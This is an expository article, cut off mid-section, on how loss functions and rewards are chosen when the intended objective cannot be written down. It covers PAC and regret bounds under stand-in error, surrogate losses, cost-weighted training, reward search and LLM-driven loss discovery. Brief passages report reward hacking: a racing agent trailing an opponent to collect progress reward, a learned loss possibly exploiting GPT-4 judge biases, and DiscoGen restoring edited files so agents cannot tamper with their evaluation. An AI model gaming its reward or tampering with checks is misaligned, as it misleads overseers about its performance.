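# Where loss functions come from when they are not given in advance, and what learning guarantees then mean

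## What a loss function is and what learning guarantees assume about it

A loss function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome of a decision or prediction, with lower numbers being better. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers use loss functions to turn "do this well" into a quantity that a program can minimise. A spam filter might have a loss of 1 for each message it files wrongly and 0 for every other. A snowfall forecast might have a loss equal to the square of its error in inches. Researchers in some fields prefer to maximise a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

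Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a program can learn from data and how much data it needs. Most of its theorems start from a loss function that is already written down, but for many tasks that people now give to AI systems, nobody can write one down. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers want safe and comfortable driving but have no formula for it. A natural substitute is to train the car to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs. The intended objective is what the people concerned want the learner to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this example, it is safe and comfortable driving. The stand-in objective is the loss or reward on which the learner trains, which here is closeness to human driving.

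### Decisions, losses and risk

In Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022), a decision problem has possible actions, information that arrives before the choice, and a state of the world that the decision-maker does not control. A rule, which the notes call a strategy, maps the information to an action. The loss function assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

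Suppose a clinic has to decide whether to refer a patient for a further test, and the symptoms suggest a 20% chance of illness. Let a missed illness have a loss of 1, a needless test a loss of 0.1, and a correct decision a loss of 0. Referring the patient then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the clinic should refer. If both mistakes have a loss of 1, the expected losses become 0.8 and 0.2, so the clinic should send the patient home, even though the patient and the evidence are the same.

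The risk of a rule h is its expected loss over the distribution of cases:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)],

where z is a case that comes up at random and ℓ is the loss. Risk therefore depends on two things that somebody has to supply, the loss and the distribution. The learner usually does not know the distribution, so it works with the average loss on the examples it has, the empirical risk. The Carnegie Mellon notes also assume, for the time being, that the rule's own actions leave the distribution alone.

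Different losses make different rules optimal. The best single guess at an uncertain number is its mean under squared error, its median under absolute error, and its most common value if every wrong guess is equally bad. Minimising the expected loss is also a choice, since one could minimise the worst loss or the 95th percentile instead. Decision theory can find the best rule once someone has made these choices, but making them is, according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, "not something decision theory helps us with".

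### The guarantee for a fixed sample

The standard guarantee for learning from a fixed set of examples goes by the name of PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. The version for general loss functions, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, trace to Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and David Haussler, runs like this. Fix a class H of candidate rules and a loss ℓ. The class is PAC learnable with respect to that loss if some algorithm, for every accuracy ε, every failure probability δ and every distribution of cases, needs only a finite number m(ε, δ) of independent examples to return a rule h that satisfies

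R(h) ≤ min over g in H of R(g) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, it is enough to pick the rule with the lowest average loss on

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples, rounded up. The proof has two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, shows that any one rule's empirical risk lies within ε/2 of its true risk, except with probability 2 exp(−mε²/2). Adding up that failure probability over all |H| rules and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula. With 10 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs 4,794 examples.

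The guarantee has to be relative to the best rule in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem for yes-or-no classification. For any learner that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule is perfect but the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A learner therefore needs some prior restriction on the rules it considers, which H provides.

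The definition introduces the loss before any algorithm or data. The result holds for every loss between 0 and 1, which makes it useful but also means that it provides no way to distinguish a good loss from a bad one. The same 4,794 examples suffice whether the loss captures what the clinic's patients need or only the clinic's test budget.

### The guarantee for an adaptive learner

An adaptive learner is a method whose next choice or next data depend on what it has seen so far. Online learning, bandit problems (where the learner sees only the result of the option it took) and reinforcement learning all involve such learners. There may be no fixed distribution of cases, so theorists measure performance by regret, which is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus that of a stated alternative, called the comparator. The usual comparator is the single option with the lowest total loss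 in hindsight. A learner can have low regret against it and still perform badly if all the options are poor.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is Hedge, also called exponential weights. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce it with a gambler who splits a fixed stake among several friends and shifts the money as he sees how they do. With N options and T rounds, Hedge works as follows:

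1. Give each option i the weight exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(i)), where Lₜ₋₁(i) is the option's total loss so far and η is a learning rate.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities pₜ(i), and choose an option at random with those probabilities.
3. Receive the losses ℓₜ(i) of all N options, each between 0 and 1, and add them to the totals.

If η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret satisfies

E[regret] ≤ √((T ln N) / 2).

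The proof tracks the sum W of all the weights. In each round ln W falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, less a correction of at most η²/8. W is also always at least the weight of the best option. Together these facts bound the regret by (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the stated η minimizes that bound. Freund and Schapire's original bound was about twice as large. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the smaller bound and shows that it can hardly be improved. If every loss is a fair coin flip, every learner has an expected total loss of T/2, while the best of N options loses about √((T ln N)/2) less than that by chance when N and T are large.

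Regret grows with the square root of T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires remarkably little. Freund and Schapire make no assumption about how the losses arise, and an adversary may even pick them after looking at the learner's probabilities. But the losses do have to arrive. Step 3 of the algorithm is "receive the losses", and the regret in the theorem is regret on exactly those numbers. (A learner that sees only which of two options somebody preferred cannot carry out step 3 at all.)

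### When the loss is a stand-in

Suppose now that the learner trains on a stand-in. Write R(h) for the intended risk of a rule and S(h) for its stand-in risk, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every rule in the class. Let h be a rule whose stand-in risk is within a of the lowest available, and let g be the best rule on the intended objective. Then

R(h) ≤ S(h) + e ≤ S(g) + a + e ≤ R(g) + a + 2e.

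The outer two steps use the bound on the error, once for h and once for g. The middle step holds because h is within a of the best on the stand-in, and so at most a worse than g on it. Therefore h is within a + 2e of the best on the intended objective. The argument has the same form as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's proof that picking the rule with the lowest empirical risk works, with the stand-in in place of the sample.

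The factor of 2 can be reached. Suppose two rules have intended risks of 0.45 and 0.55, and a stand-in puts both at 0.50. The stand-in is off by 0.05 for each rule, but because it ranks them equally, a learner may choose the second, whose intended risk is 0.10 higher than the first's, or twice the stand-in's error.

More data and better optimisation reduce a. They do nothing to e, and this is why Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that a learner can fail the true objective with no estimation or optimisation error at all. In their driving example one model predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another and handles rare hazards much worse. Hazards are so rare that average imitation loss favours the more dangerous model. (Their remedy extends PAC learning from one loss to many requirements, each with its own distribution and acceptable level of loss.)

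Requiring the stand-in to be accurate for every rule is demanding, but a small average error is not enough. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 rules have a risk of 0.2 on both objectives, and the last has an intended risk of 0.9 and a stand-in risk of 0.1. The average error is only 0.0008, but the learner picks the last rule, whose intended risk is 0.7 higher than that of any other. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a finer inequality that separates the two directions of error. In terms of loss, the learner does well if at least one near-best rule does not look much worse than it is, and no rule looks much better than it is. The second condition is far harder to meet because a single rule can violate it. The bound also shows that a constant error is harmless, because the two terms cancel if the stand-in is too high by the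 same amount for every rule.

The online version follows from the same reasoning, one round at a time. If the stand-in loss of every option is within e of its intended loss, then in each round the learner's intended loss is at most e above what the stand-in shows, and the comparator's is at most e below. Over T rounds,

intended regret ≤ stand-in regret + 2eT,

and for Hedge the expected intended regret is at most √((T ln N)/2) + 2eT. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove a more general form, in which the added term is 2C and C is the sum over rounds of the largest error in each. They have in mind a recommendation system whose feedback includes clicks from malicious users, while its operator cares about the honest ones.

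With N = 10 options and e = 0.05, the two terms behave very differently:

| Rounds T | Hedge term, total | Hedge term, per round | Error term, total (at most) | Error term, per round (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.107 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The two terms are equal at about 115 rounds. After that, the error dominates the bound, and more data shrinks the average of the first term but not that of the second.

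A better algorithm cannot remove the second term. Suppose the two options with losses of 0.45 and 0.55 come up in every round, a coin flip decides beforehand which is which, and the stand-in shows 0.50 for both. The learner can't tell which option is better, so its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 500 whatever it does. If it always picks the worse option, its regret is 1,000. Amir and colleagues use a similar construction to show that regret of order C is unavoidable in their setting.

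The error does damage because it persists in one direction. Much larger errors can be nearly harmless if they average out, as they do in bandit problems. The algorithm EXP3, which Seldin derives from Hedge, observes only the loss of the option it chose. It divides that loss by the probability of having chosen that option and fills in 0 for all the others. Any single estimate can be far from the true loss, but each is right on average, and the bound on expected regret becomes √(2TN ln N). For N = 10 options and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679, and per round it still shrinks towards zero as T grows.

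The guarantee also depends on whether regret is counted on the corrupted or the uncorrupted losses. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, studies the case where the uncorrupted losses are independent draws and one option is better on average by a fixed gap. The regret added by corruption then grows with the square root of C, rather than linearly as in Amir and colleagues' bound. But Ito counts regret on the corrupted losses, and notes that the linear bound is already tight for regret on the uncorrupted ones. Regret should be counted on the corrupted losses if the corruption changes what really happens, and on the uncorrupted ones if it changes only what the learner observes. A stand-in objective that mismeasures what people want changes only what the learner observes, so the square-root bound is a guarantee about the stand-in, not about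 what people want.

Some recent theory drops the assumption of a known loss. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies when a learner can improve on an existing model using only data about people's preferences, without knowing the reward. The learner must still be given a class of possible rewards, and learning is possible exactly when a measure of that class's complexity, its "alignment dimension", is finite.

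When nobody can write down the intended loss, how useful a learning guarantee is depends on how the stand-in was obtained and whether the guarantee still holds with an error of size e. The way the stand-in was obtained determines how large e is and whether anyone can know it.

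## Losses derived from costs, noise models, computation and search

People usually derive a loss function from something they already know or are willing to assume, such as what mistakes cost, how measurement errors are distributed, which summary of the data they want, what a computer can minimise, or which results they would accept at the end of training. Each derivation needs a starting point that comes from outside it.

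### Costs of a decision

The most direct way to derive a loss function is from the costs of mistakes, which Abraham Wald made the basis of statistical decision theory in the 1940s. Suppose a missed case of an illness costs 9, a false alarm costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of illness is p, sending the patient home has an expected cost of 9p and treating the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treating has the lower expected cost when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. In general, if a miss costs a and a false alarm costs b, the threshold is b/(a + b).

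The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. It is 0.01 when the ratio is 99 to 1 and 0.5 when the costs are equal. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) credit the threshold formula to Charles Elkan's 2001 work. They add that no single threshold exists for more than two classes, so the decision-maker has to calculate the expected cost of every option and choose the one with the lowest.

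This derivation needs somebody to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. It also needs a trustworthy probability, which usually comes from a model itself trained on some loss.

### Noise models

A statistician may know more about how the data arose than about how much harm errors do. Suppose each measurement y equals the true value f plus random noise. The maximum likelihood estimate is the f that makes the observed data most probable. If the noise is Gaussian (the bell curve), the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/2σ²), where σ is the spread of the noise. Its negative logarithm is (y − f)²/2σ² plus a constant, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of squared errors.

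Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has a density proportional to exp(−|y − f|/b), so the same step gives absolute error. For yes-or-no outcomes it gives the log loss, which is −ln p if an event with forecast probability p happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Reward models fitted to people's comparisons get their loss in the same way, from an assumption about how noisy the comparisons are.

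The assumed noise distribution can greatly change the estimate. Given the measurements 0, 0 and 10, the estimate is 3.33 under Gaussian noise and 0 under Laplace noise, which makes large errors more likely.

Squared errors on noisier measurements are divided by a larger σ² and so count for less. A weight in a loss function may therefore reflect either how reliable a case is or how important it is, and the formula alone does not show which. A hospital whose instruments have perfectly Gaussian noise may still consider underestimates much worse than overestimates, which the noise model does not account for.

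### The quantity wanted

People can also choose a loss according to which summary of the data minimizes it. Statisticians say that squared error "elicits" the mean and absolute error the median. Suppose three winter days bring 0, 0 and 10 inches of snow. The total squared error of a guess a is 2a² + (10 − a)², which falls from 100 at the median, a = 0, to its minimum of 66.7 at the mean, a = 3.33. The total absolute error is 13.3 at the mean and only 10 at the median. A town that pays for snow clearing by the inch needs the mean, and a visitor who wants to know what a typical day is like needs the median. If the loss is 9 for every inch of underestimate and 1 for every inch of overestimate, the best guess is the 90th percentile, which here is 10.

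In *Loss Function Semantics*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford (writing as jl, 2007) calls the elicited quantity the meaning of the loss, and argues that the natural order is to choose the meaning and then derive the loss. A reader objected that in decision theory the loss comes first, because it is the negative of the user's utility, and the mean or median is just whatever minimises it. Langford replied that people new to machine learning often find it hard to specify their loss, and that a list of losses with known meanings helps them. The reader's order seems right when somebody knows the decision and its costs. Langford's order suits a forecaster who can't foresee how people will use the forecast, though someone still has to decide which quantity those people need.

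Some quantities have no loss that elicits them. Langford asked for a loss that elicits the mean of the values between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and a reader sketched an argument that there may be none. The variance is a simpler example of a quantity that no loss elicits. A number that is certainly 0 and a number that is certainly 10 both have a variance of 0, so a loss that elicited the variance would make 0 the best guess for each. The best guess for a fair coin flip between the two numbers would then also be 0, because the expected loss of any guess on the coin flip is the average of its losses on the two numbers, but the variance of the coin flip is 25.

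When the quantity wanted is a probability, the losses that elicit it are the proper losses. Leonard Savage studied them in 1971 as a way to get people to report what they really believe. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss from reporting the probability p when the outcome is y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is proper if, for every true probability q, the report p = q minimises

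q ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q) ℓ(p, 0),

and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log loss and the squared error (y − p)² are both strictly proper, but the absolute error is not. If q = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster does best by exaggerating.

Proper losses are closely related to cost thresholds. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, suppose a miss costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, so that acting is right when the probability of the event exceeds t. If the event happens, a forecast of p leads to a miss at every threshold above p, and the costs of those misses add up to (1 − p)²/2. If the event does not happen, the false alarms at thresholds below p add up to p²/2. Squared error is therefore twice the total cost over all thresholds, weighted equally. The log loss is also a total over thresholds, but it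 weights each one by 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Autor and colleagues trace decompositions of this kind to Savage and others. Choosing a proper loss therefore means choosing which cost ratios matter most, unless one predictor can serve all of them at once.

### Losses chosen because a computer can minimise them

Sometimes the loss is clear but hard to minimise. The maker of a spam filter may care only about the share of messages it misfiles. The filter gives each message a score s, with a positive score meaning spam, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for other mail. The filter is right when the margin m = ys is positive. A small change to the filter usually changes no signs, so the error count has zero slope almost everywhere, and training methods that follow the slope have no direction to move in. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors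 is also NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large problem.

Programmers therefore minimise a surrogate loss that is easier to handle, commonly the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), or the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)). In 2006 Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out when this substitution is safe. Their condition is that, for any input whose two labels are not equally likely, scores with the wrong sign can't bring the expected surrogate loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. A convex surrogate (one whose graph never bends downwards) meets this condition exactly when its slope at m = 0 exists and is negative.

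Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score s and labels it "spam" if s is positive. If a message has a 70% chance of being spam, its expected hinge loss for scores between −1 and 1 is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 − 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 1, where it is 0.6. Any score of 0 or below has an expected loss of at least 1, which is at least 0.4 above the minimum. Such a score labels the message "not spam", which also raises the chance of error by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. The excess error is likewise no more than the excess hinge loss at every other input, so the same bound holds for the filter's overall classification error. Other surrogates give weaker bounds. With the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is s for spam and −s for other messages, a filter within 0.02 of the lowest possible loss may still have an error rate 0.2 above the lowest possible.

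A surrogate is a stand-in objective with a proven link to the objective it replaces. But the proof assumes that the learner can choose any rule, and real learners choose from a restricted class. Suppose the rule must have the form s = wx. In 80% of cases x = 1 and the label is +1, and in the other 20% x = 10 and the label is −1. Any positive w gets 20% wrong and any negative w gets 80% wrong. Yet the average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, because the few cases with a large x dominate it, so minimising the surrogate perfectly gives four times as many errors as necessary.

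The surrogate also affects how the rule can be used later. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the logistic loss recovers the probability of each label. The hinge loss, as one of Langford's readers pointed out, recovers only whether that probability is above one half. A patient with a 20% chance of illness would get the same score as a patient with a 1% chance, so a doctor could not later apply a 10% threshold.

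### Training on the true costs

When the costs of errors are known, developers of medical classifiers often build them into the training loss by multiplying the loss on the more serious cases. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this practice on CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects chest diseases in X-rays. They trained versions of it to detect pneumonia in 112,120 X-rays, with 70%, 90% or 99% of the weight on the pneumonia cases. The predictions became less informative when that weight was too high. They conclude that weights closer to equal are better for almost any reasonable objective, possibly even for someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

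Autor and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They used the 91,324 X-rays with a single label, and trained networks to sort them into classes in two ways. In weighted training, one disease counted 99 times as much as any other class. In the alternative, the network trained on the ordinary log loss, and they applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. If the network gives class y the probability q(y) and the class has weight w(y), the corrected prediction is

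w(y) q(y) / Σ w(k) q(k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on everything else, a 5% chance of pneumonia becomes a prediction of 84%. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Each figure below is the mean over five runs of the lowest weighted loss reached on test images.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
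|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Training without the weights did better every time, even though the measure is the loss that weighted training minimises. In every row except infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them.

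Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a training loss has to determine both what to predict given what the network has learned and how much the network gains by learning more. Heavy weights lead to the right predictions but can reduce the gain from learning more. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 30% chance of pneumonia and half have a 60% chance. With a weight of 99, the best predictions are 98% and 99%, so telling the two halves apart hardly changes the output. Compared with treating everyone as having a 45% chance, telling them apart reduces the ordinary log loss by 6.7% but the weighted loss by only 3.5%.

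The practical gains are smaller than the table suggests. Autor and colleagues also scored the final classifications by the human's own weights. The score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change, to three decimals, for cardiomegaly or infiltration. They describe the effect in the earlier two-class work as statistically significant but economically small. Weighted training did beat uncorrected ordinary predictions, so the costs have to be applied at some stage. The results favour learning probabilities with a strictly proper loss and applying the costs when the decision is made. They do not cover tasks with a sequence of decisions, where probabilities and costs are harder to separate.

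### Searching for a reward

Reinforcement learning is the main method for tasks with a sequence of decisions, and there too the best objective to train on may differ from the one that matters. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were interested in how evolution could have given animals their sense of reward. They define an optimal reward as

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)].

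Here R is a set of candidate rewards, and h is the whole history of an agent that learns from a reward r in R in a randomly drawn environment. F is a fitness function that gives each history a score. The agent receives r but not F, and an outer search picks the r whose agents have the highest average fitness.

In their main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry, and water adds nothing. But the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and many of them led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best was:

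| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst in a hungry agent, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. The size of the penalty matters. The best value was 0.04, and some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent hardly ate. In a second experiment, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

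Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better by making up for the agent's limitations. In one of their experiments, an agent looked for worms in three corridors but could not see a worm until reaching it and did not remember where it had already looked. With the designer's reward, which was given only for eating, the agent ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate one every 167. When Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently, it ate one every 13 steps, because the bonus kept it moving to new places. An agent with a proper memory ate one every 9 steps.

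In another experiment, the agent could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference once the agent could plan 8 steps ahead, the most this grid ever requires. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never benefits from a reward other than its designer's.

A searched reward is therefore fitted to a particular agent and to the environments used in the search, and it may fail when either changes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over rewards based on satisfying an agent's needs. In a later test, the agent could also take a free action, unavailable during the search, that reset those needs. Learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

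Much of this searching is done by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars said they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes a similar process at Sony AI, whose system beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. When rewarded for progress along the track, the system sometimes stayed behind a fast opponent and collected its reward without trying to pass, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

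### Searching for losses with language models

Language models can now run the outer search. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Holt and colleagues used one to search for an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The DPO loss is ln(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a constant and ρ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. This is the logistic surrogate with margin βρ.

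In each round of the search:

1. GPT-4 wrote a new loss as program code.
2. A program checked that the code ran, and trained a version of the open model Gemma 7B with it.
3. The trained model answered the questions in a benchmark called MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.
4. GPT-4 received the score and proposed the next loss.

After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on tasks that had played no part in the search. They named one of them DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic and exponential losses:

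(1 − σ) ln(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ e^(−βρ),

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as βρ increases and equals one half at the start of training. The table compares DPO, DiscoPOP and the loss with the highest score in the search, which they call DBAQL. The last three columns give win rates with a correction for the length of the answers.

| Loss | MT-Bench (used in the search) | Dialogue, against GPT-4 | Dialogue, against the starting model | Summaries, against human-preferred ones |
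|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.8% | 63.3% | 82.8% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8% | 65.2% | 81.9% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4% | 54.4% | 78.7% |

The loss that won the search did worse than DPO on all three new tests. DiscoPOP did modestly better than DPO on dialogue and slightly worse on summaries. An official DPO model from another team scored 14.7% against GPT-4, almost the same as DiscoPOP. Lu and colleagues selected DiscoPOP because of its results on the new tasks, so those tasks are not an independent test of it. GPT-4 was the judge in both the search and these tests, so a loss that exploited biases in GPT-4's judgments could have done well in both.

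DiscoPOP has no guarantee like the one Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved for convex surrogates. It is not convex, and it slopes the wrong way at the start of training. The loss starts at about 0.85 and falls to about 0.79 if the model moves slightly towards the rejected response. To get below 0.79 in the other direction, the model has to move about twice as far towards the preferred response. Lu and colleagues suspect that this dip explains why, in a test where the task was to write positive film reviews, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones with β = 0.01. The search had used only β = 0.05.

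Later searches have reported larger gains, but the same questions arise. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had Gemini 3 Pro redesign GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, including its loss. They evaluated 64 algorithms by training a small model on mathematics problems. The best raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain comes from one 30-problem competition, AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). The weighted average also guided the search, so some of the gain may be luck in picking the best of 64.

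In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DiscoGen, a system that generates tasks in which an agent searches for machine learning algorithms. DiscoGen keeps the final test datasets hidden until the search is over. The discovered algorithms often do worse on these datasets than on those used in the search. The system also restores any fixed files that the agent has edited, so that the agent can't raise its score by tampering with the evaluation.

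### The outer criterion

All of these searches need an outer criterion to score the candidates. Singh and colleagues wrote down a fitness function, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4's grades, and Xia and colleagues chose six benchmarks and their weights. The general-purpose systems that *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) examines also begin with an objective that somebody stated in words. An outer criterion is itself a loss or reward, applied to the results of training instead of to single predictions or steps, so even when a search produces the inner loss, we still have to ask where the outer one comes from.

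Choosing a loss by an outer criterion can still help, because it is often easier to judge a finished result than to write a formula for every step towards it. The engineers who adjusted driving rewards until the car drove acceptably, for example, needed no formula for acceptable driving. But an outer criterion can be wrong in the same way as any other stand-in objective. The 2e bound on the harm from an inaccurate stand-in also applies to a search over losses, and the more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the criterion overrates.

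Natural selection gave animals their rewards, and artificial agents could evolve theirs, but Mathewson asks where the fitness function would then come from. He argues that people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or worthwhile, so rewards will continue to come from people. He adds that people often disagree with one another, and sometimes with what they thought the day before, which makes it hard to turn their judgements into a reward.

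## When a person's preferences can be written as one number

Turning someone's judgements into a loss or a reward means attaching a single number to every outcome. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this is possible for one person choosing between risky options. Judgements about behaviour over time must meet a further condition, which reinforcement learning researchers identified much later.

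### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A ranking alone does not show how much better one option is than another. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 0. But a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam averages 1.5 on the first scale, which is worse than Bangkok's 2, and 50 on the second, which is much better.

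Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution was to ask about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The method works if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

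- **Completeness.** For any A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and below 1.

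The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks every lottery by its expected utility. To see why the axioms are enough, we can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every other outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and we let u(x) be the chance of the best in that lottery. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with its equivalent without changing how good the whole lottery is. This leaves a lottery between only the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is the expected utility of the original.

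The utility function u is unique up to scale and shift, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b. If we rescale u so that Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such numbers have meaning only through the preferences they stand for. We therefore can't judge whether an error in a learned utility is large or small without knowing the scale. An error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 on the scale from 1 to 5.

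### Objections to completeness and transitivity

Someone choosing between careers as a surgeon and as a violinist may judge neither to be better. If they were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year for the surgeon would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Economists who equate preference with choice reply that the person will choose something, so completeness holds automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. A person forced to choose may have made no such judgement.

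Richard Jeffrey requires only that a person's preferences can be completed without breaking the other axioms, and there may be many ways to complete them. One utility function might give the surgeon 0.8 and the violinist 0.6, another might reverse the two, and the extra $1,000 might add 0.01 in both. We can then say that the person prefers one career only if every function gives it the higher utility, which isn't the case here, with or without the money. Incomplete preferences of this kind correspond to a set of utility functions, and choosing one of them adds a judgement the person hasn't made.

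The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity on the grounds that different features may matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and so prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome replies that how good a fully described car is can't depend on which car it is compared with. A practical argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay to trade around the circle and end up with the original car and less money.

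### Objections to continuity

Continuity implies that a person would accept some nonzero chance of death for $10. Many people say they would refuse at any odds. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. If someone is indifferent between staying put and a gamble with one chance of death for every 10 million chances of $10, then death is 10 million times as bad for them as $10 is good, which is a large but finite ratio.

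*Value and Unacceptable Risk* answers that the street example establishes too little. The example may show that taking a tiny risk of death is reasonable, but continuity is a requirement of rationality only if refusing such a risk is unreasonable. If a person refuses at any odds, describing their preferences takes two numbers, the chance of death and then the money, with the money only breaking ties. That rule is hard to live by, because nearly every action slightly changes somebody's chance of death, so the money would almost never count.

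### The Allais choices

Independence has the most famous counterexample. Maurice Allais published it in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

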